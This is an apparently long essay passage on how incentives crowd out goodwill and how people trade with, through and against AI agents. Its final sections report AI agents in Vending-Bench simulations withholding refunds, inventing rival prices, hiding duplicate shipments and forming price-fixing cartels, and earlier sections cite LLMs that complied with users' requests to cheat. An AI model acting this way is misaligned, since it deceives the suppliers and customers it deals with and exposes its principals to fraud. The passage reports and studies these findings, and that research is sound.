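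For one of their figures, Bénabou and Tirole set k = 1 and θ = 0.2, gave v_a an average of 4 and v_y an average of 3, and assumed that nobody minds looking greedy (μ_y = 0). The average contribution is then 4 + 3y + μ_a/(1 + 0.04y²). The table assumes that people care a great deal about looking generous (μ_a = 44), except in the last column, where they care less (μ_a = 20).

| Reward y | Ordinary effect, 4 + 3y | Image effect, μ_a = 44 | Contribution, μ_a = 44 | Contribution, μ_a = 20 |
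|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44 | 48 | 24 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 26.2 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 29 |
| 10 | 34 | 8.8 | 42.8 | 38 |
| 15 | 49 | 4.4 | 53.4 | 51 |

A reward of 5 adds 15 to the average contribution because people want the money, but it also reduces the image effect by 22, so the average falls from 48 to 41. Any reward between about 2 and 12.7 leads to a lower average contribution than no reward. For people with μ_a = 20, every increase in the reward raises the contribution. In this example, a reward can lower the contribution only if μ_a is above about 23.

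Bénabou and Tirole point out that people may behave well to show themselves, as well as others, that they are good. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past conduct. A reward can therefore weaken the evidence a good deed gives them of their own character, even if nobody else saw it.

The model fits an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people in Sweden to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. Among men, 28% agreed without payment, 37% with it, and 33% with the charity option, but the rise with payment was too small to rule out chance. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women may care more about appearing compassionate.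 In the model, that concern would make them more generous without pay and more easily put off by it. The experiment did not measure this concern, and each of the six groups was small.

A reward can also discourage people by distracting them. For *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, Chao (2017) ran a postal appeal with a charity and found that fewer people donated when the letter promised a thank-you gift. His analysis suggests that the gift drew donors' attention away from less conspicuous reasons for giving.

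### Changing the situation and taking away choice

Most people behave differently in a shop than at a friend's dinner table, and they can take an incentive as a sign of which setting they are in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked for the US president's staff in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran late, and staff came back on Saturday morning without complaint because they felt the work was important. The president then ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings almost disappeared, although nobody had insulted the staff or revealed anything new about the work.

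The same review describes how Boston's fire department ended unlimited paid sick leave in December 2001 and began docking the pay of firemen who took more than fifteen days. Ten times as many firemen called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The fire commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the next year sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. The firemen may have felt that the department now treated sick leave as an allowance to use up. They were also angry, so the case doesn't separate the effect of the changed situation from the effect of the insult.

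A reward may also reduce the pleasure of having chosen freely. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite an experiment in which children under two eagerly fetched objects that an adult could not reach. Those who were given a toy as a reward then helped 40% less often, and concern for reputation is unlikely to explain the drop in children so young. A 1999 meta-analysis by the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled the results of 128 experiments. Expected rewards such as money or prizes made people less willing to continue an interesting task once the rewards stopped, while praise made them more willing. Most of these experiments used puzzles and games, so they are better evidence about enjoyment than about keeping promises.

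Bowles and Polanía-Reyes add that incentives may shape how people acquire their values over time. If so, a firm that pays for every favour might eventually employ people who have never learned to do favours without being paid.

### How often incentives backfire

An incentive can crowd out goodwill and still improve behavior overall. Suppose a bonus would lead an entirely selfish supplier to pack ten more pallets with care each month. If it also weakens the goodwill of the bakery's actual supplier, so that he packs four fewer with care, the bakery still gains six. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common and crowding in less so. They also cite cases in which incentives worked almost exactly as textbooks predict, such as the pay of American windscreen fitters. Researchers mostly run experiments on crowding out where they expect goodwill to matter,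 so the review cannot show how often an ordinary bonus or fine does harm.

Blood donation, where the debate began, now provides some of the best evidence against Titmuss. For *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards raised donations, and more valuable rewards raised them further, without increasing the share of would-be donors who were unfit to give. A substantial part of the rise came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without rewards, so total supply rose by less than donations at the drives with rewards. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same economists offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. The cards again raised donations and had no lasting effect after the offer ended, whereas the increase in late pick-ups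 at the day-care centres persisted after the fine was removed.

A less encouraging meta-analysis by Claudia Niza, Burcu Tung and Theresa Marteau (2013) pooled seven studies with 93,328 participants and found that incentives had no clear effect on whether people donated. The best estimate was that incentives raised the odds of donating by 22%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 9% fall to a 63% rise. That range is compatible with the gains Lacetera and colleagues measured, but hardly with a large fall of the kind Titmuss feared. *Do Market Incentives Crowd Out Charitable Giving?* reports laboratory experiments modelled on organ donation after death. Incentives raised the supply there too, although they influenced poorer participants the most.

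The evidence that control has hidden costs has also weakened. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated Kosfeld and Falk's experiment four times with 476 people. Workers again gave less voluntarily when the employer imposed a minimum, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from the minimum. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used real labour-market data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for such costs. Workers in that study did return kindness, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on their results.

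Some apparent crowding out may be a response to lower pay. In gift-exchange experiments, an employer offers a wage and the worker decides how hard to work, usually working harder when the wage is generous. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* finds that explicit incentives reduce voluntary effort in these games, but mostly because employers who use them also offer lower wages. At the same wage, workers give about as much voluntary effort with the incentives as without them. An employer who added incentives and kept the wage up might therefore lose little goodwill.

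Incentives can even strengthen good conduct, an effect called crowding in. In experiments where members of a group contribute to a common fund, people sometimes spend their own money to fine those who contribute nothing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes class this as crowding in because the fine comes from equals defending a shared norm. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in *Norms and Contracting* (2012) that a required minimum often does no harm when the two sides have also informally agreed how to behave. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied both how much traders trusted each other and how well contracts were enforced, and found that trust sometimes mattered more when enforcement was strong. This qualifies the earlier experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which perfect enforcement made long-term relationships disappear.

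A large reward for a measurable task usually works. An incentive is most likely to crowd out the wish to behave well when it is small, arrives in a relationship that ran on goodwill, and looks like an accusation or an attempt to take more than a fair share. The bakery and its box supplier rely on goodwill, and an agent that made a claim over every late delivery could easily meet the other two conditions.

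### Whose goodwill AI agents put at risk

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. On that view, it also has no goodwill for incentives to crowd out. The motives at risk are those of the people who trade with the agent, work beside it or delegate decisions to it.

People who trade with agents may face many more explicit incentives than before. Adding a penalty to a contract used to take a lawyer and an awkward phone call, so many small favours never had a price. An agent can write a separate fee for each kind of delay with almost no effort, and small fees are the kind most likely to backfire. Language models may also favour such terms. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models acting as employers chose among contracts based on enforceable incentives, trust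 or bonuses. They tended to choose enforceable incentives over trust, and the choices of models that deliberated longer were closer to what economic theory predicts. An agent with that tendency might add penalties to a relationship that had worked well without them.

An experiment in *When Punishment Fails* (2008), by Daniel Houser and colleagues, suggests that having a program set the penalty would do little to preserve the supplier's goodwill, even though he might take less offence because a program cannot distrust him. The experiment resembled Fehr and Rockenbach's, except that in one version chance, rather than the investor, decided whether the trustee faced a fine. When the investor asked for a lot relative to the fine, most trustees who faced one returned nothing, whether the investor or chance had imposed it. Trustees seem to have compared the fine with the cost of obeying, as the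 supplier compares the penalty of 20 with the cost of his overtime. An automatic penalty could therefore crowd out goodwill without insulting anyone, and the supplier may feel insulted anyway, since he knows that the bakery's owner chose the software. Other experiments study how people react to machines as trading partners.

Agents can also change who sees a good deed. Bénabou and Tirole treat μ_a as the wish to look generous multiplied by how visible the deed is. If the supplier's rush order becomes a line in a log that nobody at the bakery reads, visibility falls. In their example, a fall in μ_a from 44 to 20 halves the average contribution, from 48 to 24, although nobody has offered a reward or charged a fee. An agent that told the owner about the favour, or asked her to ring and thank him, would make it more visible.

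The supplier also finds it harder to tell whether the bakery is being kind. If he knows that its agent maximises long-run profit and the agent waives a penalty, he can infer that the agent expects to gain from doing so, but not whether the owner is decent. He may still deal with her, but he would be relying on her incentives rather than her decency.

An employee who works beside an agent may lose discretion she used to have. Suppose the bakery's human buyer can still forgive a late delivery, but the agent now records the cost of every exception and reports it each month. She may take the report as a sign that the owner doubts her judgement and stop making exceptions, or stop doing the unpaid extra work that kept suppliers loyal. Later studies of control found weak results, so we should not assume she will react this way. Much may depend on whether the bakery lets her help decide what the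 agent records.

To write an objective for her agent, the owner may have to decide how many cents a box her supplier's loyalty is worth, which she never used to price. Schelling's colleagues stopped coming in on Saturdays once their time had a price, and an owner who has valued her supplier's loyalty at two cents a box could likewise start to see him as a cost. This is speculation by analogy, since none of these experiments involved people writing objectives for software. She might instead find that the relationship is worth more than she thought.

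A bargaining agent may do the most damage by pushing down the price it pays. Gift-exchange experiments suggest that voluntary effort falls mainly because wages do. If so, a supplier whose margin the agent cuts will show it less goodwill, even if it never mentions a fine.

### Tests on language models

Almost no one has tested whether language models show crowding out. Researchers have offered models money, but mostly to see whether they would do better on tasks such as arithmetic or puzzles, which involve no goodwill for the money to displace.

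Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. The models already solved every addition problem, so payment could not have raised their accuracy there, and their failures at counting zeros may reflect a lack of ability. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference on difficult academic questions.

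Promises of reward affect what models say and choose. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for a wide range of tasks, from writing code to counting to a billion. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made the models more likely to pick the rewarded task when choosing between two. The effect on the quality of their work varied by model. Telling them that the task was meaningless lowered effort and performance. Nahum and colleagues make no claim about inner experience, and the models may simply have learned from human writing how people talk and act when offered money. But a model that has learned this might also have learned how people act when they find a reward insulting. The researchers did not test for that. They never withdrew a reward to see whether motivation fell below its starting point,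 and they did not measure honesty or fairness.

The result that looks most like crowding out probably has another cause. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested whether agents built on language models could work out which behaviour a community required before it would share its benefits. The agents also copied pointless habits from those around them. When the researchers penalised these habits, nearly all the models became worse both at the required behaviour and at the task itself. The paper's explanation is that the agents could not tell the required behaviour from the pointless habits, so the penalty suppressed both. Similarly, if the bakery penalised a buying agent for needless courtesies, the agent might also stop honouring the customs that suppliers cared about, even though its goal had not changed.

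Repeating the day-care study with language models would require a comparison group that played the same number of rounds without a fine, like the four centres in Haifa. In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) had three models, all now superseded, play a game in which each player can keep some money or give the other player double the amount. People in an earlier study cooperated less as the stakes rose. The models did not, but each of them cooperated most in whichever game came first and least in whichever came last, regardless of the stakes. If experimenters introduced a fine halfway through a series of such games, they would see cooperation fall even if the fine had no effect.

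They would also need to know how the model behaves when nobody has told it what counts as winning, because crowding out can only be measured against that baseline. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) criticises existing simulations for not showing this. Their agents develop norms, such as contributing to a common fund and punishing those who do not, but the researchers have usually told them the payoffs, and a model may recognise the game from its training data. Such experiments show that models can sustain norms, but not what they would care about unprompted.

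Experimenters could test this directly by giving an agent several months of simulated dealings with a supplier, without scoring it, and recording how often it forgave an honest mistake. They would then pay it for each penalty it collected, stop paying, and see whether its leniency returned. This would test only the effect of an offer made in words, and that effect lasts no longer than the agent's record of the offer. Training a model on profit could have a more lasting effect because it changes the model itself.

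## How people behave when they trade through or with machines

When a bakery buys boxes through an AI agent, the owner still decides what to ask the agent for, and the supplier still decides how to treat it. In experiments, many people have let a machine cheat for them when they would probably have been honest themselves, and many have taken advantage of a cooperative machine. In other experiments, machines made people more cooperative. Differences in how the experiments were set up explain some of the conflicting results.

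### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested delegation with a standard measure of honesty. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die, reported the results, and earned the reported number in cents for each roll. Honest reports earn about 35 cents on average and reporting all sixes earns 60, a gain of about 25 cents. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory.

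In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. The researchers gave different groups different ways of instructing the machine:

- With rules, the participant stated which number the machine should report for each face of the die.
- With examples, she chose one of three sets of past reports to train it on. One set was honest, one always reported a six, and one sometimes exaggerated.
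- With a goal, she set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Among people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who delegated to a machine by giving it rules, 50% among those who gave it examples and 15% among those who gave it a goal. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they had, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first experiment.

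Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the machine should get it. She collects the money from the lie but has asked only for profit, so in terms of Bénabou and Tirole's model, she has weaker evidence against her own character. The fall from 95% to 75% with rules is harder to explain this way, and the researchers had not expected it. Perhaps people find it easier to write a lie down once than to tell it ten times.

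People use other people in a similar way. Köbis and colleagues build on older experiments such as Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In that experiment, a player could divide money herself or leave the decision to someone else. If that person chose an unfair division, the losers mostly punished him rather than the player who had delegated. Sanjiv Erat's *Avoiding Lying* (2013) found that some people prefer to have another person deceive for them.

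An owner who tells her agent to get boxes at the lowest cost has set a goal. If the agent claims refunds for undamaged boxes, she receives money from a fraud she never requested and may never hear about. (Participants in Project Deal, a trading experiment covered in the next section, did not notice when their agents got them worse deals.) But in the die-roll task, lying was the only way to raise profit, so anyone who preferred profit to accuracy could see that this required false reports. A bakery can cut its costs honestly in many ways, and most owners who set a cost target are not asking for fraud. So we can't infer from the 15% figure how many owners would accept cheating, though it does suggest that people use an excuse when a machine's controls provide one.

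### What human agents refuse and language models carry out

People instruct a language model in ordinary sentences, much as they would an employee, so the two sets of instructions can be compared directly. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

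Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn a bonus by following instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same title, 42% of them complied with requests for full cheating, such as "please cheat for the maximum", while GPT-4 complied with 93% of such requests.

In a second task, closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. Participants also asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending on average that a machine declare 82.9% of their income and a person 85%.

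An employee's reluctance is thus a safeguard that firms rarely take into account. If the bakery's owner told her buyer to invent damaged boxes, the buyer might refuse, or claim for fewer boxes than the owner wanted. The leasing agents whom RealPage's developer thought too sympathetic were a milder example. A firm that replaces such people with software saves their wages but loses this safeguard, unless somebody builds in an equivalent.

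Köbis and colleagues tried to do this with short messages. One said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, another that inaccurate reporting of a die roll is dishonest, and a third flatly prohibited such misreporting. The prohibition, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. Whoever writes such a prohibition has to foresee the particular kind of cheating, the same difficulty that leaves contracts incomplete. A ban on false damage claims would not cover an agent that invented a rival quote to get a discount.

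Without such messages, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. All four models are now out of date, so these percentages may not describe current ones. GPT-4 was the easiest to restrain, even though it was the oldest. The results of the experiments with rules, examples and goals are less likely to become outdated, because those experiments measured what people asked for.

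In another study, participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If buyers of commercial agents choose the same way, a developer could lose customers by making an agent honest. However, 74% of participants in the language-model experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, which is some evidence that people would not rush to use dishonest software.

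None of these tasks involved a trading partner. People who lied about die rolls took money from the experimenters, people who evaded taxes took it from a charity, and neither would have to face those they had cheated again. The bakery's owner knows the man her agent would be cheating, and that may restrain her more than any message in the software.

### Why a favour from software may earn little

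The supplier's response to an agent depends partly on why he thinks it acted as it did. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) define reciprocity as a response to perceived kindness, which depends on both the fairness of the outcome and the other person's intentions. If they are right, people could be more grateful for a discount offered by a person than for the same discount offered by a program.

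Economists often study such responses with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2001) reports that across hundreds of experiments, people rejected offers of less than 20% of the money about 40% to 60% of the time. Most said such offers were unfair.

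The proposer's intentions affect these rejections. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995), people were more willing to accept a small offer when a random device had made it. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), people rejected the same low offer less often when the proposer could not have made a better one.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, questioned Blount's method because participants in the version with human proposers had to make decisions in both roles before learning which one they would have. The two versions therefore differed in more than the source of the offer. In their own experiment, two players started with 12 points each. The first could give the second up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from the second. The second could then send points back as a reward, or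 punish the first player by giving up points to take away three times as many.

In one version of the experiment, the first player chose his own move. In the other, an experimenter rolled dice in front of the second player to decide the move, using odds copied from the choices of earlier human players. Second players rewarded and punished much less after the dice. With the dice, 30% of them neither rewarded nor punished, compared with none when the first player had chosen.

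This could make kindness unprofitable for the bakery's agent. In the storm example, waiving the penalty cost 2, and a later favour from the supplier was worth 4.5 in today's money. Suppose the supplier would return the favour 60% of the time if the owner called him herself to waive the penalty, but only 30% of the time if a program waived it. The expected return falls from 2.7 to 1.35, which is less than the cost of waiving, so an agent that estimated this drop correctly would collect the penalty.

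Harsh treatment should also cause less offence if it comes from something without intentions. Falk and colleagues point out that politicians and business leaders like to say "there is no alternative", because people blame a decision-maker less for what he could not avoid. A firm might be tempted to have an agent deliver its price cuts for the same reason.

But unlike a pair of dice, a buying agent has an owner, and the supplier could credit her for the waived penalty, particularly if he knew she had told the agent to be lenient. Experiments with machines can test whether people do think this way about software.

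### People who exploit cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told American participants whether they were playing a person or an AI. In one game, the trust game, the first player could end play at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself and none for the first player.

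Participants trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human partner (78% against 74%). But when the AI made the trusting move first, only 34% of participants cooperated in return, compared with 75% when the partner was human. These participants had expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, so low expectations of the AI do not explain why they reciprocated less.

A first player who trusts gets 70 or nothing, so trusting beats the safe 30 on average only if more than 30/70, or about 43%, of second players return the trust. When the first player was human, 75% did, and trusting earned an average of about 52. When the first player was an AI, trusting earned only about 24, less than the safe 30. A machine that learned from these results would stop trusting people, and Karpus and colleagues warn that future machines might learn this from their own dealings.

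In one experimental game, a player's cooperation could only be an act of kindness, because it put her own money at risk for no extra gain. About fifty people received this kindness from a person, and 43% of them returned it. About fifty others received it from an AI, and 22% returned it. Those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

The participants did not seem to be trying to beat the machine. In one game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner would earn less than by cooperating, but more than the partner. There, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people see a human partner's cooperation as a personal sacrifice, but a machine's as something its programmers made it do, which would fit the experiments with dice.

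The reaction varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American participants. The people in Japan played the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. In Japan, 56% returned an AI's trust and 66% returned a person's, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. By the calculation above, an AI that trusted the Japanese players would have earned about 39, more than if it had not trusted them.

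Developers who want their agents to be decent may therefore have to consider how people will treat a decent agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, people may routinely exploit them. If a bakery's agent forgives every late delivery, its suppliers could learn to ship late, as Bernstein's grain buyer feared his own suppliers would if he lost his right to punctual delivery.

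### When the machine acts for a real person

In most of those experiments, the AI did not play on anyone's behalf. In a repeat of two of the games, the AI earned money for an institution, and participants still exploited it in the trust game. An AI market agent usually acts for a person or firm that bears its losses, so people might hesitate to cheat it.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied 2,905 people playing five games in pairs. ChatGPT could make the decisions for one participant in each pair, who kept the resulting money. Although a person received the money either way, people behaved worse towards ChatGPT than towards a person in all five games. They trusted it less, cooperated less and offered it 6% less when dividing money.

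The table shows these results alongside those from the United States and Japan. In each cell, the first figure is for a human partner and the second for a machine.

| Choice | Karpus and colleagues, United States | Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT acting for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner | 74%, 78% | 68%, 79% | 74%, 62% |
| Returned the partner's trust | 75%, 34% | 66%, 56% | Returned 8% less to ChatGPT |
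| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49%, 36% | 41%, 42% | 56%, 49% |

When the machine was playing for another person's money, people kept back only a little more from it than they did from a person. The gap was far larger among the Americans who faced an AI playing for nobody. People may therefore exploit an agent less severely when a real person stands to benefit from its earnings. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways, including how they measured returned trust.

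Dvorak and colleagues also found little support for the idea that people respond less to a machine's intentions. Their measure of reciprocity was 0.62 towards ChatGPT and 0.63 towards people, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did expect less kindness from ChatGPT than from people, and they cared less about an equal outcome. But they did not tolerate stinginess from ChatGPT as people had from a random device, and they demanded slightly more from it before accepting an offer. A firm's agent may therefore cause offence if it makes harsh demands.

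People who used ChatGPT could answer seven questions about their personality to try to make it resemble them, but this did not improve how others treated it. Hiding the use of ChatGPT did improve treatment. When participants did not know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, although they expected many others to have delegated. People also delegated slightly more often when nobody would find out (41% against 38%).

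An owner who conceals her agent would thus avoid the penalty, at least for a while. Karpus and colleagues worry that if people can never be sure whether a partner is human, they may come to treat humans as badly as they treat machines. Dvorak and colleagues found no sign of this, but their participants took part in only one session, so suspicion had little time to develop.

Nearly all these results come from single encounters between strangers. Researchers prefer such games because a player who expects to meet his partner again may be kind out of self-interest. The games therefore measure the general morality that Granovetter thought too weak to support much trade, and leave out the ties between people who know each other. If the box supplier cheated the bakery's agent, he would lose the bakery's future orders, however little guilt he felt. Exploitation seems more likely in single purchases,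 and easier searching may make those more common.

Repeated play did not always lead people to cooperate with machines. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jacob Crandall and co-workers in which algorithms learned over repeated games to get people to cooperate, as long as people thought they were playing a human. In a later study by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and co-workers, cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing a machine. People in these games had a history with the machine but no long relationship with its owner.

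### Treating other people differently afterwards

The erosion hypothesis also predicts that dealing with agents makes people treat each other worse. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments, with 2,425 participants, that tested whether such dealings affect how people later treat each other.

Each participant first received an unfair share of money or work from either an AI or a person. In both cases, they then played an unrelated game in which they could give up some of their own reward to punish a human who had behaved selfishly towards others. In the first experiment, 18.7% of those treated unfairly by a person gave up some of their reward to punish, compared with 11.7% of those treated unfairly by an AI.

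The gap was about ten percentage points in two further experiments, one run a year before the release of ChatGPT and the other a year after, so greater familiarity with AI had evidently not removed the effect. In the last experiment, the unfair treatment concerned time instead of money, and the second game had real consequences. In that game, 77.4% of participants punished after a person had treated them unfairly, and 64% did so after an AI had. Participants blamed the AI less, which seems to have reduced their desire to punish anybody.

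Reputation relies partly on people punishing cheats who never harmed them. If a supplier isn't bothered when an AI agent takes unfair advantage of him, he may care less when he next hears that a person has cheated someone else.

However, Zhang and colleagues compared an unfair AI with an unfair person, not with fair treatment. Unfairness from an AI may dull people's sense of injustice, as the researchers believe, or unfairness from a person may make people angry, and they take that anger out on the next selfish person they meet. In the second case, people who dealt with the AI were behaving normally. The experiments measured punishment within minutes of the unfair treatment, so they do not show whether the effect builds up over months of dealing with agents or wears off within hours.

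Pleasant machines may instead affect how people see each other. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes a series of experiments in which people saw emotionally skilled robots and assistants as more humanlike, and then tended to see other people as less human. Making the bakery's agent warmer might improve its own dealings but lead the supplier to see other people as less human, though that doesn't mean the supplier would cheat them.

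### When machines make people cooperate

Köbis and colleagues cite two studies that, unlike their own, found that delegation increased cooperation. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people cooperated more when they programmed a machine to act for them than when they acted directly. Programming the machine seemed to make them focus less on the immediate selfish gain. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied groups whose members had to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. Groups that delegated to artificial agents contributed more and succeeded more often.

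The results may differ because people had to decide different things. In the second study, participants committed in advance to a way of behaving, so they could not back out in anger or when tempted. The dial in the die-roll task required no such plan and gave people an excuse for taking the money. The bakery's owner might get the benefit of commitment by deciding, before a late delivery annoys her, how her agent should treat a supplier after a storm. Telling the agent to maximise profit would not commit her to any particular treatment of the supplier.

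Machines can also improve how people behave. Karpus and colleagues review studies by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis in which a few bots helped groups of people coordinate and cooperate. In another study, a talking robot that did not hide that it was a machine cooperated with people more efficiently than people did among themselves, although people still cooperated less with the robot than with one another.

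The strongest contrary result with language models comes from *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They had a new partner each round and briefly exchanged messages with that partner before playing. Some played with people, and others knowingly played with one of three types of agent. A selfish agent pursued its own payoff, a cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and a fair agent balanced both players' interests with a slight preference for its own.

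People cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agent, and also with the cooperative one, even though it kept all its promises. Talking well can't have been enough to secure cooperation, since all three agents did so and often got people to agree to cooperate. The fair agent differed by sometimes breaking these agreements, so a person who planned to exploit it risked getting nothing. Exploiting the cooperative agent carried no such risk.

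Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, and less with agents that broke them often. But the agents also differed in other ways, so this correlation is not a good enough reason to build dishonesty into a buying agent. An agent might protect itself equally well by honestly warning that it will stop cooperating with anyone who cheats it. People cooperated as much with the fair agent as with each other, but they still broke their promises to it more often.

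The experiment also differs from the single encounters in Karpus and colleagues' games. People played ten rounds, each with a different partner, and could learn how that kind of agent behaved. Similarly, if many bakeries used the same model, a supplier who had exploited one agent would know what to try on the next.

Firms already use such agents with real suppliers. Wang and colleagues mention that Pactum's software negotiates with vendors for Walmart and closes deals in days instead of weeks or months. A fast deal may mean that the vendor welcomed the speed, or that the vendor accepted poor terms because there was nobody to argue with. To learn whether the software reduces vendors' goodwill toward Walmart, researchers would need to compare these vendors with those who still negotiate with a person, looking at how they deliver and whom they help first in a shortage.

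## What AI agents do when they are told to maximise profit

In simulated markets, some language models told to maximise profit have lied to suppliers and fixed prices, while others given the same instructions earned more without lying. Researchers can observe this in a simulation because they write the instructions and can read every message. Firms rarely publish the targets they give their negotiating software or the messages it sends to suppliers.

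### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Its score depends only on its final bank balance. According to the research group Epoch AI, the simulation includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The Arena is a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company's tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the Arena's instructions threaten the less profitable agents with shutdown.

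Early in 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It ended the year with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, as TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports. When a customer complained about an expired Snickers bar, Claude agreed to a refund but did not pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes, according to the website Claude World. It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought from nobody else, although it had bought from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, and Claude placed only one more order with it.

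Newer models still invent rival offers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which cut the agent's cost per soda by about a quarter. Another time, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its purchase history. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

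Grok 4.7, made by xAI, wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, which suppliers rely on buyers to mention. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to stop selling.

Many human buyers also bluff about rival offers, and some would keep the extra shipment. Andon Labs' results show that these agents break norms, but testing the first claim of the erosion hypothesis would require counting human buyers' lies under the same rules.

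### Price-fixing among the machines

Futurism reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it.

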